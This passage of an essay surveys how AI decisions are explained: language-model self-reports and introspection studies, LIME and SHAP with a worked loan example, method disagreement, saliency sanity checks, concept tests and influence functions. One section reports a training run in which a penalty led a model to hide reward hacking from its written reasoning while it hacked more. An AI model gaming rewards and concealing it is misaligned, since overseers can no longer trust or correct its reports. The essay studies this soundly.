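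Leaving out the factor that decided an answer is a serious failure of faithfulness, even if every sentence in the reasoning is true. But the model might have had access to that information and never learned to report it. Mayne and colleagues also point out that hint tests only work on models that hints can sway. As models improve, fewer of them fall for a planted answer, and the test reveals less about how they explain themselves.

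People fail similar tests. In experiments from 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the actual causes. Few would conclude from this that people can't explain their decisions. If a loan officer who makes such mistakes can still be an explainer, similar mistakes don't by themselves disqualify a language model, though they do affect how far anyone should rely on its explanations.

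### Training models to describe themselves

Li and colleagues used hints to test whether training could improve self-explanations. They added a randomly chosen hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether it changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then trained both a copy of Qwen and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the hints' effects on Qwen. The hint made a difference in about half the cases, so a model that always predicted a change would be right only about half the time.

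The trained copy of Qwen gave a completely correct prediction 83.4% of the time, and Llama did so 58.1%. Untrained Qwen was completely correct only 8.9% of the time, largely because it rarely predicted that a hint would change anything. The gap between Qwen and Llama is far larger than the differences Mayne and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues asked for a specific prediction after training, whereas Mayne and colleagues measured how much ordinary explanations helped someone else.

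In a second task, the researchers ran Qwen on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed. The trained copy of Qwen exactly predicted the results of 64.0% of such swaps, against 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. This information wouldn't help an applicant, but it concerns the mechanism that Sarkar thought a model's account couldn't reflect.

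Results from a third task complicate the idea that self-knowledge is responsible. Models had to describe which kinds of text produce a given pattern of activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the pattern would be active, with 100 as a perfect score. On activations from ordinary text, the model's own trained copy scored 49.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 49.3. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other.

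*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar finding from research on models' judgments about language, where similarity between models largely accounted for the apparent advantage of self-reports. If a very similar model can do as well as the model itself, the access isn't private in the way people often suppose their access to their own thoughts is. A lender could get an equally good account of a decision from a model closely related to the one that made it. This weakens the argument that the model has to be the explainer because only it has access to its reasons, but it doesn't reduce the account's practical value.

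The trained copy that gives the explanations is no longer identical to the model it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they chose the arrangement because they wanted to explain existing models. A lender that did the same would use one version of the model to decide on loans and a slightly different version to explain the decisions.

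The researchers also supplied the correct answers for training. They decided what counted as an influence and measured it by removing the hint. The model must have learned to do more than reproduce the results of their method, because the tests used new cases and a different model with the same training did worse. The researchers still decided which questions the explanations would answer.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies models that train on a fixed set of descriptions of their behaviour while that behaviour shifts. The models' own descriptions ended up more accurate than the ones they had trained on. A model that only repeated its training would have kept giving the old descriptions.

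An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, comes closest to the loan case. The researchers trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The models reported the weights accurately, and they couldn't have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. A lender's language model that had learned to weigh income and tenure in an unusual way might also be able to report how it weighs them.

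Plunkett and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored knowledge about the model's own habits instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens. This matters to the applicant because "I generally give tenure twice the weight of income" could describe the model accurately and still be wrong about a particular refusal, where something else, perhaps an odd phrase in the application, decided the result.

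### Whether models can observe their own processing

Reports on a single decision would be more trustworthy if models could detect what was happening inside them at the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that they sometimes can. Researchers used a method called concept injection, adding a pattern that represents a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected anything. The Claude models in the study answered accurately in some circumstances, and the most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best.

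Singh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to introspection. In the original design, a model could succeed by detecting that its state was unusual, without detecting that anyone had interfered with its activations. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the new trials on the original Claude model because outsiders had no access to it. They have therefore shown a weakness in the design, but not that Claude would fail the new trials.

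Researchers found a more basic flaw in studies where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models had probably worked out the labels from what the texts were about, as an outside observer would.

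Other findings support the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting other models'. It also reports that a model can pass standard tests of describing internal states without any access to the internals of the model it describes.

Singh and colleagues deliberately set a high standard by asking for evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such. In their example, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would not qualify, because it could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

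An explainer doesn't need to meet that standard. An applicant wants to know what led to the refusal and what would change it, and an unsophisticated mechanism that reported this reliably would be good enough. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by much the same inferences they use to understand others, yet these philosophers don't deny that people explain themselves. The sceptical results still limit what anyone can claim for the model. Researchers have good evidence that models can describe their own tendencies and that training can make them much better at it, but much weaker evidence that a model can observe how it reached a particular answer.

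### How training changes what a model discloses

Even a model with excellent access would have to put the information into words, and training affects whether it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A coding model might, for instance, write a program that recognises the test cases instead of one that solves the problem.

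According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. A developer who looked only at the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working. But solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics associated with hacking, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

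In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The penalty on the reasoning therefore seems to have caused the silence about hacking, though this was one small run and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

The model composed every word of the reasoning and nobody at Google edited it, so the model is its author in Goffman's sense. Yet the penalty changed which facts appeared, and selecting facts is one of Miller's three tasks in explaining. The developers affected that selection without making it, and nobody had set out to make the shortcuts harder to detect. It is therefore hard to call the developers the explainers on Achinstein's theory, which requires an intention to produce understanding. Given the penalty's effect, it is just as hard to treat the text as the model's independent account of what it did.

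Training can also make models more likely to acknowledge what influenced their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to say when a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, had influenced them. This raised the rate of acknowledgement from 8% to 42%. The rate rose further, to as much as 94%, when the researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded following misleading cues. After this second stage, 6% of responses exploited a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for models that had skipped the first stage.

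A high rate of acknowledgement doesn't prove that a model can tell which cues affected it, because it might mention every cue it finds. The two studies together also make it hard to interpret reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut. The model may not have taken one, or its earlier training may have discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts. The text looks the same in both cases, so a reader would need to know how the developers trained the model, which users of commercial models rarely do.

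Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, according to a passage from the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The commentary suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason why reasoning is becoming harder to monitor anyway. A company could follow the policy and still affect what its models disclose, for example by rewarding final answers that sound confident and tidy.

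A lender could make a similar mistake with refusal letters. Suppose its language model counts frequent job changes against applicants and gives this reason in its letters, and applicants complain. Staff rate these letters poorly, meaning only to improve the wording, and the developer retrains the model on the ratings. The model might then stop mentioning job changes but still refuse people because of them. The new letters would cite income or tenure and probably draw fewer complaints. To find the missing reason, someone would have to alter the job history in an application and see whether the decision changed.

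## What the explanation method contributes

An investigator could test whether job changes affected a refusal by editing one application by hand and running the model again. LIME and SHAP automate this process, often repeating it thousands of times for a single case, and reduce the results to a few numbers. Whether that makes the method the explainer depends on how much of the answer it determines and how much people decide before it runs.

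### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the premise that even a very complicated model may behave simply near any one case. The software works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
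4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results.

In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score per unit. LIME looks for the amounts that give the lowest total, over all the copies, of:

weight × (model's output − simple model's output)²

The user also limits how many features the simple model may include, so that people can read the result.

A miniature version works on the refused loan applicant, who scored 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose we make four copies, with income one level lower or higher, or tenure one year shorter or longer. The lender's rule scores them 3, 9, 4 and 8. One linear model fits all five cases exactly:

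score = 6 + 3 × (income − 2) + 2 × (tenure − 3)

For applicants similar to this one, one more income level adds 3 points and one more year adds 2. Income is the bigger factor, so LIME would have reported only income if the user had set the limit at one feature.

The linear model goes wrong further away. It gives the applicant who moved to a better-paid job, with income level 3 and no tenure, a score of 3 instead of 0. LIME's explanation of the refusal holds for small changes, but not for one as large as a new job.

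The way LIME alters a case also limits what it can explain. For images, it switches patches of the picture on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the presence or absence of a patch doesn't capture a tint across the whole picture.

### How Shapley values share out a score

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. The features take the place of the members, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and that of a case chosen for comparison, called the reference point.

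The calculation starts from the reference case, switches its features one at a time to the applicant's values, and credits each feature with the change in the score. The order of switching can affect the credit, so the rule averages over every possible order. Two features have only two orders, which makes income's share:

share(income) = ½ × [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(tenure)]

Here v is the model's score when the features in brackets have the applicant's values and the others have the reference case's values. Swapping "income" and "tenure" gives the formula for tenure.

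Suppose the reference point is an approved applicant with income level 4 and four years in the job, who scored 16. With the refused applicant's income and the approved applicant's tenure, the score is 2 × 4 = 8. With the incomes the other way round and the refused applicant's tenure, it is 4 × 3 = 12. The shares are therefore:

- Income: ½ × (8 − 16) + ½ × (6 − 12) = −7
- Tenure: ½ × (12 − 16) + ½ × (6 − 8) = −3

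They add up to −10, the whole gap between 16 and 6, and income is the main reason for it.

We can also compare the same refused applicant with a different approved one, who has income level 2 and six years in the job, for a score of 12. Their incomes are equal, so switching income doesn't change the score, and tenure accounts for the whole gap of −6.

| Reference point | Its score | Income's share | Tenure's share | Main reason |
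|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 4, tenure 4 | 16 | −7 | −3 | Income |
| Income 2, tenure 6 | 12 | 0 | −6 | Tenure |
| Both, averaged | 14 | −3.5 | −4.5 | Tenure |

The model, the applicant and the method are the same in every row, but the main reason changes because each row compares the applicant with a different person who scored higher. Miller's account of contrasts would lead us to expect this, and none of the rows contains an error.

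The last row is closest to ordinary practice, in which SHAP compares a case with many others at once. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that for several common methods, the shares against a group are the average of the shares against each member. In their model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had the largest share in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average share was close to zero because positive and negative shares cancelled out.

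They also tested the choice of reference point on a model of real loans, using a high-income borrower whom the model had rejected. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed irrelevant, each with a share of 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, those shares rose to between 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the biggest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. The change was smaller than in the invented example.

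SHAP still leaves such choices open, although Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score meets three conditions, including that the shares account for the whole output and that a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. In the loan example, this result settles how to divide the score when the effects of two features overlap. The approved applicant scored 16. Switching income alone lowers that score by 8 points and switching tenure alone lowers it by 4, but switching both lowers it by only 10, not 12. The effects overlap because the loan rule multiplies income and tenure, and Shapley's rule splits the 2 points of overlap equally between them.

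The proof determines how to divide a gap but leaves open which gap to use. Merrick and Taly found that several methods with the same claim to uniqueness gave significantly different shares for the same input, even when computed exactly. The methods fill in the "switched-off" features differently, and one of them can even credit a feature that the model doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

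### When methods disagree

The miniature LIME makes income the bigger factor, whereas SHAP assigns income a value of zero if the reference point has the same income. A data scientist who ran both would have to decide which result to put in the letter. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

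Almost none of them worried about differences in the raw numbers, which they considered incomparable. They thought methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature helped or hurt. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. For images, agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of a picture almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels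 showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method called Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which result matched their intuition. Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is a poor way to check whether the model is wrong.

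The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on the 14 people who said they met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and two used measures such as faithfulness.

Later studies still find conflicts between methods, though often not about the most important features. On the German loan data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that the SHAP methods all had the same top ten features, but LIME shared only six of them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used a larger set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on that data, but their rankings agreed too weakly to rule out chance.

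The same method can give different explanations when the input data is represented differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical inputs into bands. With three bands, this typically shifted about 5% of SHAP's total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not those at the top. With five or more bands, LIME's results changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. This kind of change would probably not affect a letter that gave only the top reason, but it might affect one that listed six.

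Settings had a larger effect in work on satellite radar images of floods. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, covered parts of each image and measured how the model's output changed. The maps of which areas mattered contradicted each other when the size, shape or replacement values of the covered areas varied. Replacement values can have a physical meaning in radar images, so a patch meant to be neutral may add evidence.

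The choice of explanation method can change which model appears to have the more stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the regions each explanation method highlighted overlapped before and after the last phase of training. Under one method, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under another, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643.

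Attributions can disagree because of the model as well as the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method to different types of model that make the same prediction, and finds that their attributions can still differ.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because the true explanation is harder to reach and it is easier to be wrong in different ways. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the idea of a single true explanation that every method approximates. They compare methods to magnifying lenses that show different aspects of a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods start from different assumptions about, for example, the reference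 point and what it means for a feature to be absent.

The loan example supports Biecek and Samek, since −7 and 0 are both right for income, but their defence doesn't cover every conflict. In 2019, the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 reference cases. With 100 cases in Merrick and Taly's bike model, the margin of error on the hour's share ran from −36 to 15, so a user couldn't tell whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. Two such runs might disagree only because both were imprecise. To check whether conflicting results can both be right, a data scientist can give both methods the same reference point and the same treatment of absent features. If exact calculations of the same quantity still differ, at least one is wrong.

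Developers can also remove the conflict by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and developers can adjust how much disagreement remains. This could be useful if the resulting model is simpler. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods can share a mistake, and it doesn't show which comparison an applicant cares about.

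### When the tool is a language model

Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation of a prediction as a simple model that stands in for the complex one. LIME's linear formula is a model in this sense. In automated interpretability, the tool is a model in a much stronger sense, because it is a language model that writes descriptions of the parts of another network. Researchers in this field call the language model the "explainer".

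In a well-known 2023 example from OpenAI, GPT-4 acted as the explainer, describing individual neurons (the small units that make up a network) in the much older GPT-2. It received passages of text with a number for each word showing how strongly the neuron had responded, then wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. For a neuron in a lender's language model, the description might be "mentions of leaving a job".

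To score the description, the researchers gave it to a simulator, another language model that predicted from the description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in passages of text. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real responses, with 1 for a perfect match. Li and colleagues scored their models' descriptions of activation patterns on the same principle.

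A good score means that a description predicts when the neuron responds, not that the neuron affects the model's decisions. A neuron could respond to every mention of leaving a job and have no influence on refusals. To check for influence, researchers would have to suppress the neuron and see whether the decisions changed. A short description may also cover only part of what a neuron does, and the score then depends on which passages the researchers test.

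Language models can also put the output of other methods into words. Pratama and Tseng averaged the SHAP and LIME results for each loan application, passed the top four factors and their directions to a small language model, and told it to write two or three sentences about how the factors affected risk. In one case they audited, the text said that three of the four factors increased the risk when, according to the attributions, they reduced it.

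The faulty version would have given an applicant a fluent letter that contradicted the lender's own analysis. The instructions alone didn't prevent the mistake, and nothing in the system compared the finished text with the numbers. Pratama and Tseng therefore recommend checking each text after the model writes it. This is one case from a small model, so it can't show how often current models make this mistake.

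### One mechanism or several

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what algorithm they carry out. This would avoid the problem of reference points if there were exactly one correct account of what the network does internally, because a method that found it would leave nothing for anyone to choose.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on logic functions, which let them check every candidate explanation. One such function is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program can compute it by checking that at least one input is true, then that they aren't both true. Checking whether only the first input is true or only the second is true always gives the same result.

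Looking inside a network may not reveal which program it uses. The researchers found that several sets of components could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the usual test of matching a network's internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. The networks were tiny, and stricter tests might eliminate some of the candidates, but the results show that more than one explanation can pass the current tests.

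How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A network could compute the loan score by multiplying income level by years in the job, or by adding the income level once for each year. For an income level of 2 and three years in the job, both methods give 6, and both imply the same advice for the applicant. An engineer who wants to modify the network needs to know which method it uses, because a change that works for one could fail for the other.

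People also make choices when they explain large networks. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) describe how researchers replaced parts of a language model with more readable components, removed those that seemed unimportant, and grouped the rest under labels. One group had the label "Michael Jordan", but some of its components responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. The researchers who built the replacement acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee it had learned the same mechanisms as the original.

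### The method as a measuring instrument

An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, using a reference pressure that the pilot sets. On the runway, it reads zero if the pilot sets it to the pressure at the airfield, and the airfield's height above sea level if the pilot sets it to sea-level pressure. Both readings are correct, and the altimeter does not determine which height the pilot needs.

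SHAP closely resembles the altimeter. Once someone has chosen the approved applicant with income level 4 and tenure 4, income's share is −7, and anyone can check the calculation. Shapley's formula gives no reason to choose that applicant over the one with income level 2 and tenure 6. LIME also needs someone to set how close a copy must be to count and how many features to keep. If users leave these settings alone, the software applies its defaults, which a person also chose.

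Engineers can check an altimeter against a surveyed height, but no one can measure the "importance" of income independently of some definition of importance. Instruments also normally come with a label saying what they measure, so no one thinks a thermometer and a humidity gauge disagree when they show different numbers. LIME and SHAP results are both presented as how much each feature mattered, so differences between them can look like disagreement. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for this reason, and Zhong would keep a record of the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each explanatory claim. For the loan, this could be as simple as writing "compared with an approved applicant who has income level 4 and four years in the job" next to the −7.

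Morreale and colleagues think that comparing explanation methods to instruments often assumes too much. They distinguish treating a method as a lens, which shows what is already in the model, from treating it as a mirror, which shows a distorted version of what is there. They prefer a view based on the work of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, in which the apparatus, the model, the people and the context together produce what we observe, so an explanation doesn't exist in the model beforehand.

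They are right that −7 isn't stored anywhere in the lender's rule, but the rule and the two applicants' details fully determine it. A data scientist who got −5 would have made a mistake. Someone has to choose the comparison, but after that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The altimeter is a better analogy than a lens or a mirror because its reading depends on a setting and can still be wrong.

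If LIME and SHAP are instruments, they aren't explainers, even though Ribeiro and colleagues use that word for them. They do part of the work of explaining. LIME selects features, which is one of Miller's three tasks, but it follows a fixed rule and can't adjust to what the applicant wants to know. We wouldn't say that a thermometer explains the weather just because it selects the day's highest temperature to record.

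The comparison to an X-ray machine fits language-model explainers less well. A model that describes a neuron chooses which pattern in the data to mention and how to word it, and two models might describe the same neuron differently. The model's role is closer to that of a radiologist writing a report. In Goffman's terms, the language model is the author of the description, but the researchers still set the question by selecting the neuron, the passages and the form of the answer.

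Agents that plan their own experiments contribute more to an explanation. MAIA, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2024, investigates networks that process images. A user asks, for example, what a certain neuron responds to. A language model that can also process images then generates or edits test pictures, runs the network on them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. The user asks the main question, but the agent, unlike an altimeter, chooses the smaller questions that lead to an answer.

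A similar agent at the lender could ask the refused applicant whom they were comparing themselves with. If the applicant mentioned the colleague with the same income level and five years in the job, the agent could run SHAP with the colleague as the reference point and get 0 for income and −4 for tenure. If the applicant then mentioned plans to change jobs, the agent could test the effect of that change and find that the score would drop to 0. SHAP would still be an instrument, but the agent would be using it much as a loan officer might. The agent would need access to the colleague's file, which the lender probably wouldn't allow for privacy reasons.

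## What the data contribute

SHAP produced different reasons for refusing the applicant depending on whose file it used for comparison, although the model stayed the same. Data about other people can even make an explanation include a reason that the model never used.

### A reason from outside the model

Suppose a second lender's model uses only income, and its score equals that income. The lender's records also contain a rating for each applicant's district, which in those records always matches the applicant's income. An applicant who is one unit below average on both gets a score one unit below average. The lender's data scientist uses Shapley values to divide that difference of −1 between income and district.

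The calculation adds the applicant's details one at a time and tracks the expected score. If it adds district first, the expected score depends on which past applicants' incomes it averages over. If it averages over all past applicants, whatever their district, the expected score doesn't change and district gets no credit. If it averages only over past applicants whose districts have the same rating, the expected score falls by 1 when it adds district, because those applicants' incomes are all one unit below average. Adding income afterwards then changes nothing.

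| Detail added first | Averaging over everyone | Averaging over matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income −1, district 0 | Income −1, district 0 |
| District | Income −1, district 0 | Income 0, district −1 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | Income −1, district 0 | Income −½, district −½ |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe results like −1 and 0 as true to the model, which doesn't use the district. The two halves are true to the data, in which income and district are correlated. The name SHAP can refer to either version. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined its values to be true to the data, but in practice used an approximation that is true to the model.

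Each version has a known drawback. Averaging over everyone means running the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a high income in the lowest-rated district. Averaging over matching applicants gives credit to features the model ignores. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on health survey data from 25,535 people, with a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but the true-to-data values made it look important because it correlates with the features that were.

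"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose. The paper tests a model of default risk trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. It ranks each applicant's features by importance, then replaces up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top. The predicted risk falls much faster with the true-to-model ranking than with the true-to-data ranking. This is expected, because changing a feature that the model doesn't read can't change its output, but a refused applicant needs a ranking whose top features affect the prediction.

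The true-to-data version did better in a search for genes. The researchers simulated patients' responses to a drug so that 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the result, then trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The true-to-data ranking found more of the 40 because it also gave weight to genes that the model had not used. A biologist doing this kind of research is interested mainly in the genes, not the model.

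In the district example, the applicant should get −1 and 0, because moving house wouldn't raise the score. A regulator might learn more from the two halves. From the 0, the regulator could conclude that the lender treats all districts alike, when in fact everyone from a low-rated district gets a low score. Chen and colleagues suggest using true-to-data values to find this kind of hidden dependence, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal it.

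*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version that accounts for why features are correlated. For a linear model, its result matches the true-to-model version if income and district share a common cause, such as parents' wealth, and the true-to-data version if each affects the other. The lender's records show only that income and district are correlated, so somebody has to specify the causal relationship.

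### Heat maps that ignore the model

Most of an explanation of an image model's output can come from the image itself. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered for the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on anything the model has learned. They replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

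Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but they no longer matched its earlier maps on which pixels counted for the label and which against.

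Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness without using a model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape, when the outline came directly from the photograph.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed the verdict on Guided BackProp in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even an untrained network may respond to it, and a correct map could look the same before and after training. They designed tasks where this couldn't happen. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp passed this test because it highlighted the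 espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that maps of pure noise do very well on the randomisation test, because one patch of noise doesn't resemble another. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers already filter out the surface of a lake, a faithful map should still not highlight it after this randomisation. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided BackProp clearly outperformed several methods that do better on the randomisation test.

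None of these critics rejects the principle that a map can't explain a particular model if it would be the same for any model. The test is now one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic, and Sarpong and Commey regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's activations into many separate features, which another language model can then describe in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, whereas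 the trained models' features became less tied to single words in later layers. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text that would show up even in a network that had learned nothing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

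### Concepts that a person supplies

In concept testing, a person adds data to ask a question about the model in human terms. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which can measure, for instance, how much stripes affect a model's recognition of zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Software runs the model on both sets and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by the model's activations. The direction from "random" to "striped" in those activations then represents the concept.

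Next, the software works out, for each zebra picture, whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's zebra score. The result is a fraction:

TCAV score = zebra pictures where the step raises the score ÷ all zebra pictures

Any set of pictures produces a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

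The concept means whatever the examples have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept learned from photographs, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits in the photographs. A lender could test whether its model penalises "unstable careers" by collecting sample applications. If most of them came from seasonal workers, the test would measure how the model treats seasonal work.

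The random pictures affect the result too. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance they cause is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so doubling the number roughly halves it. Adding examples doesn't help if the dataset is a poor choice.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene-recognition model using two sets of labelled pictures. They first used a simple method that matches the model's predictions to labelled objects. Its explanation of the "hockey arena" category included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one dataset, but playthings and roads with the other. Its explanation of "cornfield" included dogs only with the dataset in which 12.0% of the pictures contained a dog, compared with 0.5% in the other. The directions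 that TCAV found for the same concept in the two datasets were also almost unrelated. The researchers recommend explaining a model with pictures similar to those it was trained on.

### Examples the model learned from

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that are responsible for an output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of such methods. The obvious approach is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every document a large language model has read. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

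influence = gradient for the output × inverse curvature × gradient for the training example

A gradient describes how the model's error on a text would change if each weight changed slightly. If the same changes would reduce the error on both texts, the training example counts as influential. The curvature term adjusts for how strongly the total training error reacts to each change. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it in different ways.

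Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the examples these methods pick are relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they removed sentences from the training data that mentioned both places, and sentences that mentioned only one if that place was rare enough. They then retrained the model and kept only the facts it no longer got right. For these facts, they examined the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential for the original model. Even with the best method, only 35% of those sentences mentioned both places when the model had trained on a general collection of texts, and 26% when it had trained on Wikipedia.

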